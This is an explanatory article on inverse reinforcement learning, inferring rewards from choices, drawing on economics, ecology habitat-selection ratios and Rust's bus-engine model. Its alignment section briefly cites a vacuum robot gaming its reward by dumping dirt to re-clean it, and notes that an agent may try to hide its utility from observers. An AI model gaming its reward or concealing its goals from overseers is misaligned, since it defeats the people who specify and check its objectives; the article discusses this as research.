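# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring what an agent values from the choices it makes

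## The problem of reading values from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent values from the choices it makes. It is named after reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each state, or to each action the agent can take in that state) and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The rule is easy to write for chess, where a win can be worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In the inverse problem, an observer sees only the behaviour and has to find a reward function that would explain it. The agent may be a shopper, a worm, a taxi driver or a computer program. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists psychologists, control theorists and computer scientists among those who work on the problem. Economists had studied a simpler version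 of it for sixty years before it got this name.

### From "chosen over" to a number

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases alone. If a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, she reveals that she prefers A to B. The method requires her to be consistent, meaning that once she has bought A when she could afford B, she never buys B when she could afford A.

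Suppose a café charges £1 for tea and £2 for coffee one week and swaps the prices the next. A customer with £10 to spend buys two teas and four coffees in the first week, then four teas and two coffees in the second. Each week, she could have bought the other week's order for only £8. If she always prefers more to less, no fixed set of values can explain both choices.

When purchases are consistent, the observer can go beyond a ranking and attach a utility, a number, to each bundle. Sydney Afriat worked out in 1967 exactly when this is possible. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, treats his theorem as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Write p(k) for the prices and x(k) for the quantities in the k-th purchase. A utility function that explains every purchase exists if and only if there are utility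 levels u(k) and positive numbers λ(k) such that, for every pair of purchases k and s,

u(s) ≤ u(k) + λ(k) · [cost of x(s) at prices p(k) − cost of x(k) at prices p(k)].

Here λ(k) is the value of an extra pound at the time of purchase k. Bundle s can be better than bundle k only if it would have cost more, and it must be worse if it would have cost less. The café customer's orders can't meet these conditions, because each of the two would have to be worse than the other.

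The inferred utility values are less informative than they seem, because any transformation that keeps their order, such as doubling or cubing them, explains the purchases equally well. Krishnamurthy concludes that a single best estimate of the utility is of no use here, and works with the whole set of utilities that fit.

Economists have raised several objections to inferring preferences from choices, and most of them also apply to later methods based on it. A shopper who picks an orange reveals nothing definite unless the observer knows what else was on offer. Her tastes may also change between purchases without her being irrational. Some critics, including Amartya Sen, found the idea circular, because if preference just means what people choose, it cannot explain why they choose it. The circularity is less worrying when the observer uses the inferred values to predict new choices in a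 different situation.

### Tea on most mornings

People also fail Samuelson's test in mundane ways. Offered the same two drinks at the same price, the same person takes tea on some mornings and coffee on others. Random utility models, which Daniel McFadden developed for the statistics of choice in the 1970s, account for this variation. Each option has a fixed utility u, which a random shock (mood, weather, a bad night) raises or lowers each morning. The agent sees the shocks and picks the option with the higher total, but the observer can't see them, so the choice looks partly random.

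The form of the choice probabilities depends on the distribution of the shocks. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go through the usual case, in which the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, with noise scale σ. The probability of tea is then

P(tea) = exp(u(tea)/σ) / [exp(u(tea)/σ) + exp(u(coffee)/σ)].

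Machine learning researchers call this rule softmax, and economists call it the logit. Divide the probability of tea by that of coffee, take the logarithm, and everything cancels except a difference:

ln[P(tea)/P(coffee)] = [u(tea) − u(coffee)]/σ.

If a person takes tea on 73 mornings out of 100 and coffee on 27, the estimated utility difference is ln(0.73/0.27), about 1.0 in units of the noise scale. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 1.44 because of sampling error, which ten thousand mornings would cut to a tenth.

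However many mornings the observer watches, the choices cannot determine the zero point of the utilities. Utilities of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee predict 73 per cent, but so do 101 and 100, or −4 and −5. From this choice alone, the observer cannot tell someone who loves both drinks from someone who can barely stand either. The scale is also undetermined. A difference of 10 with a noise scale of 10 gives the same 73 per cent as a difference of 1 with a noise scale of 1, so a strong preference with large swings of mood looks the same as a mild preference with small ones. To report numbers, the observer has to adopt a normalisation, which means fixing some values by assumption. If coffee is set to 0 and the noise scale σ to 1, tea comes out at 1.0.

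Researchers disagree about what σ measures. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the agent always takes what is best for it at that moment, and its choices look random only because the observer doesn't know everything that affects them. Much of the machine learning literature derives the same formula by assuming that the agent gets an extra benefit from randomising, and one Bayesian method treats the randomness as error. The formula also assumes that adding an option doesn't change the odds between the existing ones. If the café adds cocoa, the shares of tea and coffee must shrink in equal proportion, so that their odds stay at 2.7 to 1. If this person drinks cocoa mostly in place of coffee, softmax with independent shocks is the wrong model of her choices.

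### Choices that lead to other choices

Coffee in the afternoon may keep the drinker awake that night, so her choice of drink can also affect how she feels the next day. The standard framework for choices with delayed effects is the Markov decision process. It has states s (rested, tired), actions a (tea, coffee) and transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function r(s,a) scores each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step the agent waits for it. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

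Two further quantities add up the future. The state value V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onward:

V(s) = expected value of r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s.

The action value Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent begins with action a:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), with the sum running over the possible next states s′.

A made-up example shows why the distinction matters. On a rested day, tea brings a reward of 1 and coffee 1.5. Tea leaves the drinker rested the next day, but coffee leaves her tired. A tired day brings no reward whatever she drinks, and she is rested again the day after. With γ = 0.9, drinking tea every day is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Waking up tired is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so one coffee followed by tea from then on is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.6. If she plans well, she drinks tea even though she enjoys coffee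 more. An observer who assumes she picks the drink she enjoys more will wrongly conclude that it is tea.

Softmax choice carries over to this setting with Q in place of u, and with V calculated on the assumption that later choices will be noisy too. The log odds of two actions are then [Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)]/σ. Rawat and Rust conclude that behaviour identifies differences in Q but not its level. Inferring rewards from those differences also requires knowing what the agent expects to happen next.

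A table with a separate reward for every action in every state soon becomes too large to estimate, so observers usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features:

r(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … + wₖφₖ(s,a).

For a car joining a motorway, the features φ might be the difference in speed from the car ahead and the gap behind it, and the weights w record how much the driver cares about each. In an early and well-known application that Arora and Doshi describe, engineers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a real remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. Because the reward is linear, the value of a policy is the sum of each feature's discounted total multiplied by its weight, so two policies with the same totals have the same value under any weights. The linear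 form also means that if the driver cares about something the observer left off the list, its influence is either lost or absorbed into the weight of another feature that varies with it.

### The inverse problem

Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the problem for control engineering in 1964, according to *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). He asked how to work out, from a system and the rule that controls it, what the rule was designed to optimise. Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning under that name in 1998. Two of his reasons, according to Arora and Doshi, were that computational models of human and animal behaviour need reward functions that are hard to specify by hand, and that a reward function transfers to new surroundings better than a policy does.

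Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". The observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and has either the agent's whole policy or a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The output is a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal.

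Inferring a reward from choices requires an assumption about how the agent chooses, and optimality is one such assumption. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the assumed link between reward and policy a behavioural model. Different behavioural models support different inferences from the same data. If the agent is assumed to be optimal, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything it does, because no action is then better than any other. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), which still uses the weighted sum of features, warns of this trivial solution. Softmax choice rules it out in the tea example, since a person with zero reward for both drinks would take each on half the mornings.

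### Copying the behaviour instead

An observer who only wants to reproduce an agent's behaviour does not need to infer its reward. Imitation learning, in its simplest form, fits a policy to pairs of states and actions, much as one trains a program to label photographs, without assuming that the actions served a purpose. This may be enough for a machine that will work in the same conditions as its teacher. Even a method that infers a reward can succeed without finding the right one. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward.

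Copying an agent's policy and learning its rewards can lead to different choices when the world changes. If the café switches to decaffeinated coffee that tastes the same, coffee no longer spoils the next day, and coffee every day is now worth 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15, compared with 10 for tea. A program that copied the drinker's policy still orders tea, while one that had the correct rewards works out the new Q and orders coffee. Finding the correct rewards is hard because a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can still give the wrong answer about the new coffee.

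Economists face the same divide between summarising behaviour and explaining it, which Rawat and Rust illustrate with Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world and has seldom varied them much, so past sales provide little direct evidence of what a low tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how the market would settle under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol leaves most citizens better off, raises more revenue and cuts emissions. These predictions are only as reliable as the assumptions used to infer the preferences.

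### Why alignment researchers took it up

Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, took up inverse reinforcement learning partly in the hope that it might teach machines what people want. Rewards written by hand easily go wrong. In a standard textbook example, a vacuum robot earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. If people can show what they want but cannot write it down, a machine might infer the reward from their demonstrations. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) includes inverse reinforcement learning among the ways to do this, but objects that behaviour alone does not single out a reward, and that the method assumes people act to get what they want directly, even when doing so is a poor way to communicate what they want. For example,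 asking for coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making it at eight for several days while a robot watches.

Another hope is that inverse reinforcement learning might show what a machine is pursuing. Ng and Russell proposed using it to find the reward that a "natural system" optimises, but the mathematics also applies to artificial systems. Krishnamurthy studies an enemy radar that adapts its signals to whatever it tracks. A drone manoeuvres in front of the radar while an observer records how the radar responds. Afriat's inequalities then show whether the responses are consistent with maximising some utility and, if they are, which utilities fit. He also asks how to build a radar that hides its utility from this analysis, which any agent with a reason to mislead its observer might also try to do.

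Inverse reinforcement learning is limited by how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its reward function. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would rule out every other reward function. If more than one would remain, the reward is only partially identifiable, and the observer can narrow it down to a set but cannot tell which member of the set is the right one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats partial identifiability as the normal case and describes the set that remains, whereas the common response has been to add assumptions until only one reward is left. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), who credit the point to Russell's 1998 paper, note that the reward stays unidentifiable even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

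## Animals choosing habitats: use divided by availability

Ecologists infer which habitats an animal prefers by dividing how much it uses each one by how much of it is available. Krebs (2021), in *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences*, traces the method to Savage's 1931 forage ratio, a food's share of the diet divided by its share of the food available. In some bluegrass fields, for example, one species of brome grass made up 0.3 per cent of the vegetation but 3.6 per cent of what the meadow voles ate, a ratio of 12. The statistician Bryan Manly and colleagues applied the same division to habitats and nest sites, and ecologists now usually call the result a selection ratio. Ivlev's electivity index, (use − availability)/(use + availability), rescales the ratio to run from −1 to 1.

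The selection ratio is a frequency ratio, which divides an option's share of the observed choices by its share under a baseline. The baseline is the distribution of choices the observer would expect from an agent with no preferences. The logarithm of the ratio is about the simplest reward estimate an observer can make, and it is exactly right under some conditions.

### Three habitats and two baselines

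Suppose forest covers 50 per cent of a study area, meadow 30 per cent and marsh 20 per cent. An observer sees an animal 200 times: 60 in forest, 100 in meadow and 40 in marsh.

| Habitat | Share of land | Share of sightings | Ratio to land share | Log of that ratio | Ratio to an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.90 |
| Meadow | 30% | 50% | 1.67 | 0.51 | 1.50 |
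| Marsh | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The animal spends more time in forest than in marsh, but an animal wandering at random would spend even more time in forest. Relative to how much of each habitat is available, the animal uses marsh more than forest. If the noise scale is 1, the reward estimates are −0.51 for forest, 0.51 for meadow and 0 for marsh.

The last column uses a uniform baseline, which assumes that an animal without preferences would spend equal time in each habitat, whatever its size. Meadow still ranks first, but forest and marsh swap places, even though the sightings are the same.

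### When the log ratio equals the reward

Suppose the animal makes a single choice, and picks option i with probability proportional to its baseline share b(i) times exp(r(i)/σ), where r(i) is the reward and σ the noise scale:

P(i) = b(i) exp(r(i)/σ) / Z, where Z is the sum of b(j) exp(r(j)/σ) over all the options j.

Dividing by b(i), taking logarithms and multiplying by σ gives

r(i) = σ ln[P(i)/b(i)] + σ ln Z.

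The last term is the same for every option, so the log ratios give every difference in reward exactly, in units of σ. They do not determine the zero point or the scale, as in the choice between tea and coffee. The result also requires b to be the baseline that actually enters the animal's choice, and the choice to have no later consequences that the animal cares about.

The right baseline depends on how the animal chooses. The formula follows from ordinary softmax if the animal chooses among pieces of land. If the study area is divided into 100 equal parcels, 50 of them forest, and every forest parcel carries the same reward, then the chance that the animal ends up in forest is proportional to 50 exp(r(forest)/σ), and the land shares are the right baseline. If the animal instead picks a type of habitat first and then walks to the nearest patch of it, the amount of forest doesn't matter, and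 the uniform baseline is right.

The 200 sightings cannot show which of these claims is right, because each baseline has a set of rewards that reproduces the shares perfectly. Data from a second study area might. If that area were 20 per cent forest, 30 per cent meadow and 50 per cent marsh, the rewards inferred from land shares would predict about 11 per cent of sightings in forest and 45 per cent in each of the other two. The rewards inferred from the uniform baseline would again predict 30, 50 and 20 per cent. This test works only if the rewards are the same in both places, and they may not be. *Conceptual and methodological advances in habitat‐selection modeling* (Northrup, Vander Wal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of closed-canopy forest that shelters animals well only in large tracts. Ecologists call such a change in selection with availability a functional response.

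Because Z depends on everything on offer, a ratio of 1 means that a habitat is about as good as the average of what is there, not that the animal is indifferent to it. If the rewards in the table stay the same but forest takes over most of the meadow, so that the land is 70 per cent forest, 10 per cent meadow and 20 per cent marsh, the ratio for marsh rises from 1.0 to 1.27. An ecologist who reads ratios above 1 as preference would conclude that the animal had come to like marsh, when only the alternatives had got worse. The ratio for marsh divided by the ratio for forest stays at 1.67.

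The conditions are easiest to meet in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the baseline. Krebs describes a fish in an aquarium with equal numbers of prey in three colours, where each prey animal was replaced as soon as the fish ate it. The fish ate 105, 67 and 28 of the three colours. Scaled to add up to 1, the ratios of use to availability are 0.53, 0.34 and 0.14. In another trial the experimenter did not replace the prey, so the favourite colour became scarcer as the fish fed. The plain ratio, computed from the starting numbers, gives the favourite only 0.49. Manly's correction for depletion, which uses the logarithm of the fraction of each colour still alive at the end, gives 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16, close to the first trial.

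### Sampling error and zero counts

Shares of use are estimated from a limited number of sightings, so the selection ratios are uncertain. *Confidence intervals for the ratio of binomial and multinomial proportions*, in R Documentation, gives a standard approximation for the variance of the log ratio, (1 − p)/(np), where p is the habitat's share of n sightings. If the observer also estimated availability from a sample, the same expression for that sample is added. In the made-up landscape, where the land shares are exact, the 95 per cent intervals for the ratios are 0.49 to 0.74 for forest, 1.45 to 1.91 for meadow and 0.76 to 1.32 for marsh.

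The variance of the difference between two log ratios is one over the first count plus one over the second. For marsh and forest that is 1/40 + 1/60, which gives a margin of 0.40. With land shares as the baseline, marsh is ahead of forest by 0.51, so the interval excludes zero. With the uniform baseline, forest is ahead of marsh by 0.41, and the interval barely excludes zero. An observer could therefore report a statistically significant preference in either direction from the same 200 sightings. More sightings would make both results more significant, because the standard error measures only the uncertainty in the shares of sightings.

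The formula also treats each sighting as a separate choice. A satellite collar that reports every few minutes records a sleeping animal dozens of times in one place, and counting each record as new evidence makes the intervals too narrow. One remedy is to discard some records. *The 4th Dimension in Animal Movement* instead weights each location by how independent it is of the others.

Zero counts cause a different problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In autumn 1988, researchers in Wyoming recorded 445 locations of six radio-collared bighorn sheep. Riverside land made up 6 per cent of the area, so sheep with no preferences would have been there about 27 times, but none of the recorded locations was there. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the count and the total, which gives a log ratio of about −4.0, but adding 1 gives −3.3 and adding 0.1 gives −5.6. If the locations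 were independent, the log ratio would have a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of about −2.2 and no lower limit. The sheep clearly avoided riverside land, but the size of the penalty is unknown.

A count of zero can also be weak evidence that an animal avoids a habitat. Clearcuts covered 2 per cent of the same area, and one sheep was in them at none of its 68 recorded locations. A sheep with no preferences would produce that result about a quarter of the time. Another of the six sheep was in clearcuts at 19 of 75 locations. Thomas and Taylor (2006), in *Study Designs and Tests for Comparing Resource Use and Availability II*, advise against compositional analysis, a popular method based on log ratios, when the animals seldom use one or more of the resources.

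### Moose tracks in Minnesota

In the winter of 1971–72, Neu and colleagues counted moose tracks across 134 square kilometres of the Little Sioux Burn in Minnesota. They found 117 tracks in four habitats, whose areas they measured from aerial photographs. Krebs reproduces the counts. The coefficients below are log ratios with forest set to zero, and their standard errors are about 0.25.

| Habitat | Share of area | Tracks | Selection ratio | Coefficient | Ratio to an equal share |
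|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior of burn | 34.0% | 25 | 0.63 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Edge of burn | 10.1% | 22 | 1.87 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Forest edge | 10.4% | 30 | 2.47 | 1.19 | 1.03 |
| Forest | 45.5% | 40 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.37 |

Moose used the two edge habitats far more than expected from their area. Krebs tests the hypothesis that moose used all four habitats in proportion to area, and rejects it at the 1 per cent level. The difference between the edge and the interior of the burn is also significant at that level. The data don't show a difference between the forest and the interior of the burn, because their coefficients are less than one standard error apart.

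The uniform baseline would overturn the ranking here too, moving forest from third place to first and the edge of the burn from second to last. Area is the more plausible baseline for an animal roaming a patchwork of habitats, but we judge that from what we know about moose, not from the tracks.

The study recorded tracks without identifying individual animals. If a few moose left most of the tracks, the standard errors are too small. A track also doesn't show whether the moose was feeding, hiding or passing through. The coefficients may not apply elsewhere either. Northrup and colleagues warn that selection coefficients typically predict well only in the area where researchers fitted them, because other areas have a different mix of habitats and the model usually omits something important.

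### From ratios to feature weights

Four habitat types make four ratios, but an animal may also respond to slope, snow depth, distance to a road and much else, until almost every site is unique. Resource selection functions therefore use a linear reward, so that the log ratio becomes a weighted sum of features. McDonald, Manly and Raley (1988), in *Analyzing Foraging and Habitat Use Through Selection Functions*, set up the problem with two distributions, one of the features of the available sites and one of the features of the sites that the animals used. In the usual exponential form, for a site with features φ₁, φ₂ and so on,

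density of used sites = density of available sites × exp(w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …) / Z.

This is the same formula as for a single choice, with availability as the baseline and w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … as the reward divided by the noise scale.

Ecologists usually find the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two classes an item belongs to. They label the animal's recorded locations 1, scatter random points over the available land and label those 0. Consider any point in the combined data. The odds that it came from the animal are the density of used sites divided by the density of available ones, times the ratio of the two sample sizes. The density of available sites cancels, which leaves

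log odds = constant + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ….

The slopes of the regression are therefore the weights. The constant depends on how many random points the ecologist scattered, so it carries no information about the animal.

The random points, coded 0, represent the whole landscape, including places the animal used. Early critics of the method worried that a 0 therefore does not mean "unused", but the derivation shows that this does no harm. Representing the landscape well can take a very large number of points. *Open habitats and species differences shape space use*, an analysis of semi-feral cattle and horses at Danish rewilding sites, drew 20 random points for every recorded location and checked that the estimates had stabilized. It divides each habitat's ratio of use to availability by the ratio for open grassland, which amounts to setting the reward of grassland to zero.

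### Features that occur together

Regression also deals with a problem that single-feature ratios cannot. Suppose land is half meadow and half forest, and half wet (near water) and half dry. Most of the meadow is wet: 40 per cent of the land is wet meadow, 10 per cent dry meadow, 10 per cent wet forest and 40 per cent dry forest. An animal cares only about water, and is three times as likely to choose a wet site as a dry one. It will spend 60 per cent of its time in wet meadow, 5 per cent in dry meadow, 15 per cent in wet forest and 20 per cent in dry forest.

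Wet meadow and wet forest both have a ratio of use to availability of 1.5, and dry meadow and dry forest both have 0.5, so the animal prefers wet ground regardless of vegetation. An observer who looks only at vegetation would wrongly conclude that it likes meadow, because it spends 65 per cent of its time there, a ratio of 1.3 against 0.7 for forest. A regression with both features would give meadow a weight of zero and water a weight of ln 3, about 1.1.

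This works because some of the meadow is dry and some of the forest is wet. If all the meadow were wet and all the forest dry, no amount of tracking could separate the two weights. Real landscapes often come close to this. In *Habitat selection of female sharp-tailed grouse in grasslands managed for livestock production*, the amount of grassland around the birds was correlated with the amount of cropland and the density of habitat edges, so the researchers kept only grassland of the three in the full model. The grassland weight therefore includes any effect of cropland or edges that varies with grassland. Across the population, no feature had a weight clearly different from zero. This doesn't show that individual birds were indifferent, because they differed widely, with about as many selecting for each feature as against it.

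Whether such weights are rewards is partly a matter of interpretation. The publisher's description of *Resource Selection by Animals*, by Manly and colleagues, defines the selection function only as proportional to the probability of use, and notes that they did not try to address how animals would choose if they acted optimally. Northrup and colleagues go further, and treat a strongly selected habitat as one that the animal, when it chose, perceived as having a higher expected benefit for survival and reproduction. Among other things, this requires that the measured features capture what the animal perceives and that the cues it relies on still indicate what they did when the behaviour evolved. They suspect that the requirements are rarely all met.

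Crowding also makes selection ratios harder to interpret. In the ideal free distribution, the classical theory of habitat selection, animals fill the best habitat until competition makes it no better than the next. Meadow may be worth more than forest to the first arrival, but once the meadow is crowded, a newcomer does equally well in either. The selection ratio for meadow is still above 1, even though the animals there are no better off than those in the forest.

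### What counts as available

Johnson (1980) objected in *The comparison of usage and availability measurements for evaluating resource preference* that the usual measures depend critically on what the researcher decides was available, often somewhat arbitrarily. In his hypothetical example, food x makes up 60 per cent of the environment but only 2 per cent of the diet. Food y makes up 30 per cent of the environment and 43 per cent of the diet, and food z makes up 10 per cent of the environment and 55 per cent of the diet. The ratio of use to availability for y is 1.4, so the animal seems to prefer it. But if x isn't really food for this animal and the researcher leaves it out, y makes up 75 per cent of the environment and 44 per cent of the diet. Its ratio falls to 0.59, and the animal now seems to avoid it.

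This example is less of a problem when the ratios are used to estimate reward. With or without x, the ratio for z is about 3.8 times the ratio for y, so the estimated difference in reward is the same. Leaving out x changes only the constant, which the choices never determined. The labels "preferred" and "avoided" flip because they depend on treating a ratio of 1 as a natural zero point.

Other mistakes about availability do change the differences. Suppose half the forest in the made-up landscape lies across a river that the animal cannot cross. The land it can reach is then 33 per cent forest, 40 per cent meadow and 27 per cent marsh, and the ratios become 0.90 for forest, 1.25 for meadow and 0.75 for marsh. Forest now ranks above marsh, because the original estimate counted the forest across the river as habitat the animal had rejected.

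Johnson's solution was to rank the habitats by use and by availability, then subtract one rank from the other. The result changes little when a doubtful habitat is included or left out, but it gives only an order of preference, not how much better one habitat is than the next. Dodge, Whitmore and Harner (1988), in *Analyzing Foraging Use Versus Availability Using Regression Techniques*, proposed regression instead of ratios or ranks.

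Johnson also distinguished four levels at which animals select: the geographical range of the species, the home range of an individual, the habitats it uses within that home range, and the food it takes at a feeding site. Each level has its own baseline, so an animal that settles in a valley full of meadow and then wanders it at random shows a strong preference for meadow relative to the region but none relative to the valley. *Smartphone app reveals that lynx avoid human recreationists on local scale* compared two such baselines for lynx with satellite collars. For each recorded location, the researchers drew 30 random points, either from the whole home range or from a circle around the location with a radius equal to the animal's average distance between fixes. The lynx avoided people relative to the nearby points but not relative to those from the whole home range.

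Northrup and colleagues accept that a researcher will never know exactly what was available to an animal. They advise repeating the analysis under several definitions of availability, since a feature that gets a similar weight under all of them is more likely to be one the animal responds to. In the made-up landscape, only meadow's first-place ranking would pass that test.

### Step selection

If availability depends on where the animal is, the baseline can move with it. An animal deep in the forest that could not reach the marsh within the hour did not turn the marsh down during that hour. Fortin and colleagues introduced step selection functions in 2005 to take account of this. They treat each step, from one recorded location to the next, as a separate choice:

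P(next location y | present location x) = m(y|x) exp(r(y)/σ) / Z(x).

The movement kernel m(y|x) is the probability that an animal with no habitat preferences would go from x to y in one time step. It serves as the baseline, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To fit the model, researchers generate alternative steps from each location, with realistic lengths and turning angles, and compare the animal's actual destination only with the endpoints of those alternatives.

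The kernel is hard to observe because recorded steps already reflect the animal's preferences. An animal that likes a narrow strip of meadow will make short steps and sharp turns to stay in it, and an observer could mistake this for how it moves in general. *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* (2024) therefore describes estimating the kernel and the selection weights together, which is the approach of *Integrated step selection analysis* (2015). This approach defines availability with a model of movement instead of a line drawn on a map, but the model can also be wrong.

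Step selection and resource selection often use the same notation, but *Inference in MCMC step selection models* (2018) points out that they give different weights. Suppose that, without preferences, an animal would be as likely to move from x to y as from y to x. Its long-run use of location x is then proportional to exp(r(x)/σ) times Z(x), so it depends on the surroundings as well as on x itself. If the animal can reach any point in one step, Z is the same everywhere and the ordinary log ratio is correct. If its steps are so short that it nearly always stays in the same habitat, Z(x) is close to exp(r(x)/σ), so long-run use is proportional to exp(2r(x)/σ) and the log ratio is twice the reward. In that case, an animal that prefers meadow to forest by a factor of 2.8 at each step would use meadow 7.7 times as intensively as forest.

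*Linking resource selection and step selection models for habitat preferences in animals* (Michelot, Blackwell and Matthiopoulos, 2017) proposes a way to reconcile the two kinds of model. It models an animal's movement on a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, a program that moves from point to point under rules that make its long-run visits match a chosen distribution. If animals moved this way, weights estimated from single steps would also describe where the population spends its time. The method recovers the correct weights from simulated tracks, but those tracks were generated using the method's own movement rules.

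Even with the right kernel, a step selection function scores each step by the place where it ends. An animal that crosses a kilometre of forest to reach a meadow takes many steps that end in forest and only one that ends in meadow, so the model assigns forest a value that belongs to the meadow.

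## A bus manager replacing engines: choices with later consequences

An observer must model how an agent plans ahead to separate the immediate value of an action from the value of the situation it leads to. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, did this for Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the city bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided for each bus whether to keep its engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. A replacement cost thousands of dollars upfront and saved money over the following years, so a single month's costs don't explain his decision to replace an engine.

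Operations researchers usually started from known costs and worked out the best time to replace a machine. Rust called his task the "inverse" problem because he started from the replacements and inferred the costs. This was eleven years before Russell named inverse reinforcement learning. Economists call models like Rust's dynamic discrete choice models.

### The records and the model

Zurcher gave Rust his records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. The engines he replaced had run for about 216,000 miles on average, but one had run for only 82,400 and another for 387,300.

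Zurcher replaced engines at widely varying mileages. If mileage were all that mattered to him, his best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage, so Rust concluded that he also acted on information missing from the records, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly or the lack of a free bay in the workshop. The model represents this information as monthly Gumbel shocks to the cost of each action. As in the choice between tea and coffee, only the agent sees the shocks, so his choices follow the softmax rule, here applied to long-run values.

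Rust fitted the model to the 104 newest buses, which gave him 8,156 monthly decisions but only 60 replacements. The state x is the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles, and there are two actions:

r(x, keep) = −w·x

r(x, replace) = −R

R is the cost of replacing an engine, and w is how much monthly operating costs rise with each 5,000 miles. Operating costs include the goodwill Zurcher thought the company lost when a bus broke down, which does not appear on any invoice. Rust set the operating cost of a new engine to zero, because adding the same amount to the cost of both actions would not change any decision.

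### Solving one problem inside another

Rust first estimated how fast the buses accumulated miles, which needs only the odometer readings. In the newer buses, mileage stayed within the same 5,000-mile step in 30 per cent of months, moved up one step in 69 per cent and moved up two in 1 per cent. He fixed the discount factor γ at 0.9999 a month and the noise scale at 1. He then searched for R and w with a method he called the nested fixed point algorithm:

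1. Guess values for R and w.
2. Find the state values V that these costs imply, by solving the softmax version of the Bellman equation,
   V(x) = ln{exp[−w·x + γ·E V(next x if he keeps)] + exp[−R + γ·E V(next x if he replaces)]},
   where E is the average over the possible mileages next month.
3. Compute the probability of replacement at each mileage. Multiply together the probabilities of all 8,156 decisions that Zurcher actually made to get the likelihood of the data.
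4. Change R and w in the direction that raises the likelihood, and go back to step 2. Stop when no change raises it further.

Step 2 is to find the fixed point. V appears on both sides of the equation, so the solution is a set of values that stays the same when the observer puts it into the right-hand side. The observer can start with zeros and repeat the calculation, but each pass only multiplies the error by γ. With γ at 0.9999, cutting the error to a tenth would take about 23,000 passes. Rust used Newton's method, which needed two passes, but each new guess of the weights still took about four minutes on an IBM PC, a quarter of it spent on the fixed point.

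### Was Zurcher looking ahead?

For comparison, Rust fitted a model of a myopic manager, with a discount factor of zero. Apart from the shocks, this manager replaces an engine only when replacement costs less than running the old one for another month.

| Buses | Discount factor | R | w | Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer (1979–83) | 0.9999 | 11.7 (2.6) | 0.0048 (0.0018) | $3.91 | −2,708.4 |
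| Newer (1979–83) | 0 | 8.3 (1.0) | 0.110 (0.026) | $126 | −2,710.7 |
| 1975 | 0.9999 | 10.1 (1.6) | 0.0023 (0.0006) | $1.71 | −3,304.2 |
| 1975 | 0 | 7.6 (0.7) | 0.072 (0.014) | $70 | −3,306.0 |

Standard errors are in brackets. Setting R equal to the average cost of a replacement, which was $9,499 for the newer buses and $7,513 for the 1975 ones, converts the weights to dollars. (Rust's own figures for the forward-looking manager are $3.75 and $1.70.) The known replacement cost also fixes the noise scale, which could not be determined from the choice between tea and coffee. For the newer buses, one unit is worth about $810, so the unobserved monthly cost of each action has a standard deviation of about $1,040.

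Zurcher replaced the engines of the newer buses about 57,600 miles sooner than those of the 1975 buses, although the replacements cost a quarter more. According to the model's estimates, he did so because the newer buses' operating costs rose more than twice as fast.

The forward-looking model fits the data only slightly better than the myopic one. If Zurcher were myopic, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time for the newer buses and about 5 per cent for the 1975 buses. Pooling the two groups lowers the figure to about 0.04 per cent, but Rust's tests show that the groups have different costs and shouldn't share one set of weights.

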